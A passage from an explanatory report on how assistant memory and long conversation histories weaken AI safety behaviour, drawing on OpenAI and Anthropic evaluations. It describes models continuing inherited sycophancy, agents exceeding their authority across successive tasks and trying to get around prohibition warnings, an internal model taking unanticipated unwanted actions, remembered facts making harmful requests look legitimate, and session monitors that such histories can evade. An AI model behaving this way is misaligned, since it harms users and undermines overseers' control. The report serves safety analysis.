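In the same passage, OpenAI said it was researching ways to keep the model's behavior robust across conversations, so that someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another still gets an appropriate response. The second chat is dangerous because the model lacks information from the first, and memory could help with that. The statement is therefore not evidence that memory weakens refusals.

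OpenAI wrote that recent "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had prompted the post, but named none of them. On the day the post appeared, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversations and gave him information about methods. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reported that OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that a court had combined several similar cases into one California proceeding. The allegations and the denial can't establish why the model answered as it did.

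### OpenAI's 95% estimate

Two months after the admission, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. OpenAI built a new set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing ones in which models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI also compared two versions of GPT-5 on long conversations in which a user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The October version was safer, and its safety held up better as conversations went on.

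OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be more than a million people. The failure rate for these users in ordinary use should be lower than the 5% that remained in testing, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

The estimate is also hard to compare with OpenAI's other results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the October version a score of 89.0% on difficult requests for self-harm instructions, up from 80.5% for the August version. It has no separate score for long conversations. The two sets of conversations may differ in difficulty and scoring, so the higher estimate for long conversations (95%) doesn't show that the model is safer in them.

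The right answer is uncertain for subtler failures. When clinicians judged whether responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. It is easier to judge a request for instructions than to judge, for example, whether the assistant has become too important to a lonely user. An assistant that reliably handles requests for instructions may still gradually stop giving warnings and encouraging users to seek help.

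### Averages over long conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives more detail about the company's methods. Its tests for sensitive situations were typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contained undesired behavior from past models. In these tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI also measured responses in live use, but failures were so rare and the trials so small that the results had wide margins of error.

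By May 2026, OpenAI had added simulated users that reply to the model's responses, so each conversation can develop differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of the assistant's messages that complied with its safety policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
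| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

The self-harm score improved sharply with GPT-5.2 and then fell in each of the next two models. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable responses during live trials. Still, the table gives little reason to assume each new model will be safer than the last in long conversations.

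Failures can also look rarer because OpenAI counts messages rather than conversations. Suppose each conversation has 20 replies and 91.3% of all replies comply, which leaves an average of 1.7 violations per conversation. If every reply had the same independent chance of failing, about 84% of conversations would contain at least one violation. If all the violations were in conversations where every reply failed, only about 9% of conversations would contain one. Anthropic counts a conversation as a failure if any part of it fails, so its multi-turn scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

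An average over all messages also doesn't show whether safety behavior degrades as a conversation goes on. A model that fails occasionally from the first reply can have the same average as one that behaves perfectly for an hour and then starts failing. To distinguish the two, OpenAI would have to report scores by position in the conversation, as Salmani and Lewis did.

### Inheriting another model's answers

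Anthropic's most useful test for studying inherited history comes from *Protecting the well-being of our users*, which it published after releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The test uses real conversations that people shared through the app's feedback button, in which they had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of them inappropriate. Anthropic had a newer model continue each conversation, a technique known as prefilling.

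The table shows how often models responded appropriately in three tests about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic ran without its usual system prompt. The results for single requests cover only those that involved clear risk.

| Model | Single requests | Multi-turn conversations | Prefilled conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
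| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.4 percentage points apart on single requests and 55 points apart on prefilled conversations. A developer that tested only single requests would have missed nearly all of the difference.

Anthropic explains that prefilling is hard for a model because the model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it. Something similar happens when a user reopens an old chat after the company has switched to a new model. If Nora had asked about covert tracking last year and an older model had begun to help, the transcript would show that help as the new model's own. The new model would have to recognize the mistake and stop helping, even if it would never have made the mistake itself.

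The test is less like the other forms of memory because the model sees the full conversation, including any signs of distress, which a summary or saved fact might leave out. The results don't show how much the history worsened the responses, because Anthropic didn't report how the same models answered the same final messages without it. The 97.2% for single requests can't serve as that baseline because it came from different messages. The test does show that a newer model can usually recover from a bad history on this subject, at least when it can read all of it.

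The models recovered from inherited sycophancy much less often. Anthropic ran a similar test with a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic didn't select these conversations for inappropriate replies, so the low scores may partly reflect conversations that needed little correction.

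Even so, Opus 4.5 had the best result in the table for recovering from a bad conversation about self-harm and the worst for recovering from sycophancy. In new conversations, it had scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy. A model can therefore be much less likely to start flattering a user and still continue flattery already in its history. Anthropic attributes the poor recovery from sycophancy partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which the model sometimes did too much, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

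### Newer Claude models

Later results vary with the subject and the system prompt. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout 99% of multi-turn conversations in which a simulated user tried to get it to break the company's election rules, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5. Both figures are far above the 60% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, so good multi-turn results on one subject are weak evidence about another.

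Single-turn and multi-turn results can also change independently between models. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

Anthropic has relied partly on the system prompt to fix safety problems. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic says it largely addressed by updating the claude.ai prompt. In July, Anthropic reported that the prompt's safety instructions also helped Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn tests.

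Such instructions clearly help in conversations of the length Anthropic tests. It is less certain that they help as much after a very long history, because Lowet and Kurzeja found that written safety instructions lost their effect in a small model as more text separated them from the request. The instructions also protect only people who use a product that includes them, so another company that builds its own assistant on Claude has to write its own.

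### What Anthropic said when it launched memory

None of those tests covers the feature that carries information between chats, which Anthropic introduced for business customers in September 2025. In *Bringing memory to teams at work*, Anthropic acknowledged that memory "introduces new safety considerations" and said it had designed the feature to avoid sensitive conversations and would keep testing before making it more widely available.

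In October, Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), the company said it had extensively tested whether memory would strengthen harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or lead to attempts to get around safeguards. These concerns overlap with the mechanisms described in earlier sections. Over-accommodation resembles the sycophancy that saved preferences can produce, and a harmful pattern could include the assistant's own past compliance.

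Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quotes Anthropic as saying that the tests identified areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement" and that it made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". OpenAI had written earlier in 2025 that memory can sometimes worsen sycophancy. Both remarks are closer to an admission about memory than the August statement is, because they concern information from past chats rather than the length of the current one.

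Neither news report gives a failure rate, a no-memory baseline, an example of a problem or a description of the adjustments. Outsiders can't tell whether the responses that needed refinement were dangerous answers or merely excessive praise. Without a baseline, they also can't tell how much of the problem memory caused or how much the adjustments removed.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) announced that chat would share one memory with Cowork, where Claude carries out tasks for the user. Memory is on by default for individual customers. The announcement describes privacy controls but includes no safety test results.

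The shared memory makes the findings of *The Memory Trap* more relevant, because a preference a user states in chat can now reach a system that takes actions. Anthropic excludes some information from memory, including criminal history and anything that violates its usage policy, but a note that Nora doesn't like confirmation questions doesn't violate any policy. The newer Claude models were much less likely to misuse such notes in the paper's experiments, so the risk may be modest, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a measurement of it.

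### Tests across chats

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports tests of how an updated ChatGPT handles risk that develops across several chats. The update included safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about serious warning signs. The table shows how much the share of safe responses rose in difficult simulated cases.

| Type of risk | Within one long chat | Across chats (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
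|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI's post doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, a rise in safe responses from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both count as 50%, but the first would leave 40% of responses unsafe and the second 10%. The figures are therefore evidence of improvement but not of how safe the model has become.

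These tests also examine only whether a model becomes more careful when a user reveals a harmful intention in one chat and makes an innocent-looking request in another. They don't examine whether innocent remembered facts make the model less careful about a harmful request, which is the concern in Nora's case and in PS-Bench. An assistant could pass the first kind of test by noticing warning signs and still fail the second by treating a hobby or a job as an excuse.

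OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message typically reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also ran the tests with safety signals from other conversations added. GPT-6 Astra showed significant gains on all of these tests, but none of them measures whether an ordinary memory profile makes the model less likely to refuse.

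### Long runs and successive tasks

Agents give developers another reason to test long histories. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer, although OpenAI gave no figures for this. Like the August 2025 statement, this work concerns one continuous history, not memories carried into a new session.

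OpenAI's tests of dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, more closely resemble how memory accumulates in use. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra and handle successive tasks in one persistent environment. In one test, an agent did an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

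OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for exceeding the agent's authority when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. The violations were of moderate severity, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, and none were severe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' work on growing memory would predict these mistakes, which OpenAI observed in its own product.

More tasks also mean more opportunities to make a mistake. A run with five tasks in between has seven in total, and one with ten has twelve. If each task carried the same independent risk, an 8.6% rate over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was 19.7%, possibly because the accumulated history made each later task riskier. The gap could also be due to chance or a difference in the tasks, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in its written account. Results for the longer sequence improved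 when OpenAI gave the agent an explicit budget for reasoning.

Clear instructions largely prevented the problem in a related test, in which permissions or the scope of the work changed partway through a single task. The agents passed 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. The other four cases involved some ambiguity about the limits. This supports the idea that agents have more trouble inferring where an old permission ends than obeying a new restriction.

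A larger time budget alone made little difference. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated time budgets from four minutes to one year and measured how often it tried to get around a warning that prohibited an action. The rate was 17.2% with four minutes and 15.0% with a year. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was unlike the model's training and that the model may have engaged less with the tasks. A large time budget also doesn't fill the context with a year of history, so the result doesn't contradict the increase over successive tasks.

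OpenAI could adapt the test of successive tasks to isolate the effect of memory. After ten earlier tasks, it could give all the agents the same final task, letting some keep their history and having others start with only the current permissions. If the agents that kept their history exceeded their authority more often on that task, having had more opportunities couldn't explain the difference. Making the final task a harmful request would show whether refusals weaken too.

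## What has been tried to keep safeguards steady

Developers can intervene at four points: what goes into memory, what the model reads from it, how the model is trained to use it, and what checks an answer or action before it takes effect. For memory itself, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends separate controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. ChatGPT and Claude already give users some control over each step. But the companies present most of these controls as privacy and convenience features, and no one appears to have published measurements of their effect on refusals.

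### What goes into memory

Information the assistant never saves can't weaken a later refusal. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. According to Anthropic, users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something on such a subject, and Claude deletes those items if they later opt out. Even for users who opt in, Claude doesn't save some information, including immigration status and financial account numbers.

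These exclusions could interrupt intent legitimation, but only for some subjects. In the theme experiment by Guo and colleagues, memories did the most harm when they matched the request. Anthropic's default should exclude two of their five themes, depression and disease. It doesn't list money trouble or loneliness, although "other similar areas" could cover them. Claude is supposed to remember jobs and communication preferences, so neither of Nora's notes would be excluded.

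Claude also never saves anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy. This could stop one harmful answer from leading to another, because no record of the first should reach the next session. But a model that mistook covert tracking for fleet management when it answered Nora could make the same mistake when deciding what to save.

Researchers have also tried to improve what gets saved, for example by recording both sides of a conversation, as Bensal and colleagues did, or by storing each permission with its original scope.

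Users can edit or delete what the assistant has saved, which could in principle interrupt any mechanism that depends on a saved note, but finding every copy takes some work. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details that the model can still use. Deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the chat it came from, and deleting the chat may leave the memory in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't remove the source. Claude's current memory also keeps notes after the user deletes the chat behind them, whereas the older version deleted the notes along with the chat.

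Users also have to recognize which notes are risky. They can't always tell by reading them, because narrowly worded notes weren't reliably safer in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Nora would probably read "prefers direct answers without warnings" and think it was accurate. A user who wants a harmful answer also has no reason to delete a note that helps them get it.

Showing users everything can also cause trouble. Willison, in *9 posts tagged "llm-memory"*, quotes Mikhail Parakhin's account of the memory feature in Microsoft's Bing. The developers first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but people objected so strongly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that the developers hid the profiles. Willison also reproduces the prompt that Anthropic supplies for moving memories over from another assistant. In it, Anthropic asks for every instruction the user has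 given about how to respond, in the user's own words where possible, but doesn't ask what situation each instruction was meant for, so the wording may transfer without that context.

### What the model reads

Some assistants keep a separate memory for each project, which limits where a memory can be used. Each Claude project has its own memory, and within a project Claude searches only that project's past chats. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside a project can't draw on chats outside it, or the reverse. When Anthropic introduced project memory, it called the boundaries between Claude projects a "safety guardrail", meaning that they keep sensitive conversations contained.

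This separation could stop a permission given in one job from carrying over to another, or keep rapport from affecting unrelated work. It should also reduce what Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage, in which memories from one part of a person's life improperly shape answers about another. The median model in their tests failed on 53% of the leakage samples. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, when the memories were about education and the questions were about health.

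But a project keeps related memories together, and related memories are the most likely to make a harmful request look innocent. Suppose Nora keeps her courier business in a project and talks about her breakup outside it. If she asks about covert tracking in the project, the assistant won't see her preference for no warnings, but the company phones and the old script can still influence its answer. If she asks outside the project, it won't see the business, but her preference can still influence its answer.

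TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that users can't keep memory on in Claude's chat while preventing Cowork from using it. A user worried about remembered permissions would have to edit individual notes or turn memory off in both.

Chats without memory remove the influence of past sessions altogether. Claude's incognito chats neither use existing memory nor add to it. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories while they remain temporary, but according to Notebookcheck (2026), users have been able to let them read existing memories since August 27, 2026. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users who want to exclude those memories must use the "Unpersonalized" setting, which also excludes custom instructions and plugins. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat that ChatGPT may draw on in future.

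PS-Bench gives the closest estimate of how a memory-free chat affects refusals, because its no-memory baseline is nearly the same setup. Memory raised the rate of harmful answers for every model tested, and a memory-free chat should avoid that increase at first. But the chat builds up its own history, so its earlier answers can still weaken later refusals. It also leaves out memories that would have made the assistant more careful.

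Software can instead load only the memories relevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two ways to select them. One kept memories whose cosine similarity to the question exceeded a threshold, and the other had a second language model choose which to keep. The table shows average failure rates.

| Filter | Cross-domain leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
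| Similarity threshold raised from 0 to 60% | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Language model chooses | 50% → 31% | Nearly unchanged | 19% → 27% |

The strict threshold was nearly equivalent to switching memory off. The language model kept most of the useful memories but barely reduced sycophancy, probably because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to a question about it. Nora's job would likewise be relevant to a question about tracking phones. Filtering by relevance is therefore a promising remedy for stray memories but not for intent legitimation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results for short-term memory also support loading less, but neither study measured refusals of harmful requests.

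Prompts can instruct the model how to use the memories it receives. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several such prompts on five models. Telling a model to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced failures but also suppressed useful personalization. Automatically revising the prompt based on examples of failures produced a better compromise. The revised prompt instructed the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. The reminder that Guo and colleagues tested works similarly and reduced harmful answers, but nobody measured how many harmless requests it made the model refuse.

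### Practice on long conversations

Training on long conversations rewards the model for answering well at the end of a history in which something has already gone wrong, or in which warning signs are spread over many messages. This directly addresses prior compliance, because the model learns that its earlier answers aren't always an example to follow.

The evidence for training is better than for any of the memory controls. Multi-turn training improved safety in *SaFeR-Steer*, and Ackerman and Panickssery nearly eliminated the influence of 48 bad examples. Neither result shows what happens in histories much longer than those used in training. Claude Opus 4.5 improved in long conversations about self-harm, which Anthropic attributes partly to the model being better at acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. If that is right, developers can keep an assistant's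 refusals steady without making it cold.

Long transcripts differ from a one-line memory, so a model that has learned to recover from its own bad answers has not necessarily learned that someone's job doesn't justify covert tracking. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest training that penalizes improper influence from memory, but they didn't try it. Such training could give the model Nora's request with and without the note about company phones, and reward it for asking whose phone she means in both cases. It would also need harmless requests where the note should change the answer, or the model might learn to ignore its memory.

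### Sending sensitive chats to another model

A product can also change which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A router already chose between faster models and reasoning models as a conversation developed. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. It trains them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and has it reason about them before answering.

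Other tests of reasoning models have had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the models' own earlier answers didn't affect them, but Meincke and colleagues could still persuade reasoning models by showing them a previous act of compliance. Pulipaka and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently help models with saved memories. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2 failed on 49.5% of the leakage samples, compared with 61.5% for the ordinary version. For Qwen3-235B, the reasoning version failed more often, on 91% compared with 76%. All four models failed nearly every sycophancy sample.

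Routing also depends on the router detecting a problem. Nora's third request contains no sign of distress, so a router that screens for distress would probably leave it with the original model. If the router switches models partway, the new model has to continue from replies that another model wrote. Anthropic's prefilling tests suggest that this is difficult, since a model reads the earlier replies as its own. OpenAI's post gives no results for conversations that changed models midway.

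### OpenAI's safety summaries

Most of these remedies try to reduce the influence of the past, but the safety summaries that OpenAI announced in May 2026 preserve earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries as short, factual notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, so they don't serve as general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context it should cover and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to the notes, for example by withholding details or calming the situation.

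Suppose Nora had said, while discussing her breakup, that she wanted to find her former partner and hurt him. Her ordinary memory might keep only her preference for no warnings. A safety summary could carry the threat into the next chat, where it would suggest that her question about tracking a phone might be part of a plan to find him. OpenAI currently limits this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and says it may later explore areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

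The rate of safe responses across conversations rose by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, but without baseline rates, how often the model still fails is unknown. Because no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time, relative gains of this size would mean the earlier rates were at most 66% (1/1.52) and 72% (1/1.39), so at least 34% and 28% of responses fell short before the update. If the gains are in percentage points, at least 52% and 39% fell short.

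The gains also combine the effects of the summaries and the training, so they don't show how much the summaries contributed. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average is fairly good, but it doesn't show how many summaries were seriously wrong, and a false record of a threat could make ChatGPT treat an innocent person as dangerous. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but OpenAI reports no separate result for people who once said something alarming, who are the most exposed to mistaken caution.

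### Checks that follow a whole session

Checks outside the model are the last chance to stop a failure. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists real-time enforcement as one of several layers, alongside policy and training. The same message can be harmless in one conversation and the last step of something harmful in another. A check that reads only that message must treat both cases the same way, so it will either miss the harmful one or block the harmless one.

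In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this for agents. Their monitor reads an agent's plan before any tool runs, then allows it, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision. It combines nine fixed rules, a scan for things like passwords, and a risk score. To follow a session, it also keeps running records of the sensitive items exposed, the permissions used, the number of unsafe attempts and the total cost.

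One study tested a monitor on 120 sessions written for the test, 95 of which ended in a step that was unsafe only in light of earlier ones. In one type of unsafe session, an agent reads private data and later sends it outside the system. Without session records, the monitor caught none of the unsafe steps. With them, it caught all 95 and interrupted none of the 25 legitimate sessions.

The result shows that missing history caused the failures, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work in real use. The researchers wrote both the sessions and the rules, and the running records closely match the types of misuse in the test. The test included only 25 legitimate sessions, so the 95% confidence interval for the share allowed runs from 86.4% to 100%, and the true false-alarm rate could be more than 1 in 10. The records also cover only one session, so the monitor would still miss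 a pattern of misuse spread over several unless the software kept the records for longer.

After a detection, the session rules use the monitor's confirmation step, which asks the user whether to proceed. This helps the innocent user in *The Memory Trap*, whose agent has wrongly learned to stop asking. It does much less against someone who wants the harmful result, because they can simply say yes.

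The monitor did worse on less familiar material. In a separate set of 200 cases written without reference to its rules, it interrupted 16 of the 35 plans it should have allowed. On AgentHarm, where harmful and benign tasks often use the same tools, it caught 70.5% of the harmful tasks but also flagged about 68% of the benign ones, judging by its reported precision. Hossain and colleagues expected this, because a plan often doesn't reveal its purpose. A script that tracks phones with the drivers' consent may look identical to one that tracks a phone in secret.

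A language model can judge purpose better, but it takes longer and reads the same misleading history. GPT-4o was more accurate than the monitor on the 200 unfamiliar cases, but took about 1.2 seconds per decision, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the monitor. Running records have an advantage here because a count of unsafe attempts doesn't change when the user has a sympathetic job or a long friendship with the assistant. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' retrieval-time monitor looks for hazardous text in memory, so it would also miss a harmless fact that makes a bad request look good.

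### What the remedies cost

Adding layers catches more harmful requests only to the extent that the layers fail in different cases. If three checks each miss 20% of harmful requests and wrongly stop 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.8% of the harmful requests but stop about 14% of the harmless ones. If all three read the same memory and it causes the same mistakes in each, they could still miss close to 20%. At least one layer should therefore judge the request without the user's personal history.

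That layer would sometimes be wrong about people with unusual but legitimate needs, such as the toxicologist who asks about lethal doses. Over-refusal also affects some users more than others. Yildirim found that mentioning a mental health condition made one Claude model refuse more harmless tasks, and safety summaries could similarly make ChatGPT refuse more harmless requests from people who have confided in it. Developers who report fewer harmful answers should also report refusals of harmless requests from the same users.

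Detecting risk across conversations requires a system to keep information that users may want it to forget when they delete a memory or open a temporary chat. As a compromise, OpenAI still makes limited use of safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off, and it can store temporary chats for up to 30 days as a safety measure. Anthropic also keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. OpenAI's exception for high-risk situations could protect someone in a crisis, but it also means that the ordinary memory controls don't govern some of the most sensitive information a person might share.

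A compromise that uses fewer resources might work for requests like Nora's. When a request looks risky, the software could have the model answer it once with memory and once without, then compare the two answers before showing anything. If the model complies only with memory, the assistant would ask a question instead of refusing. Nora would have to say whose phone it is, and the toxicologist could explain. This would require a second run for a small share of requests and no extra record of the user. It wouldn't catch requests that the model answers even without memory, and a user could lie in reply. Researchers could test it with the paired runs they already use to measure the effect of memory.
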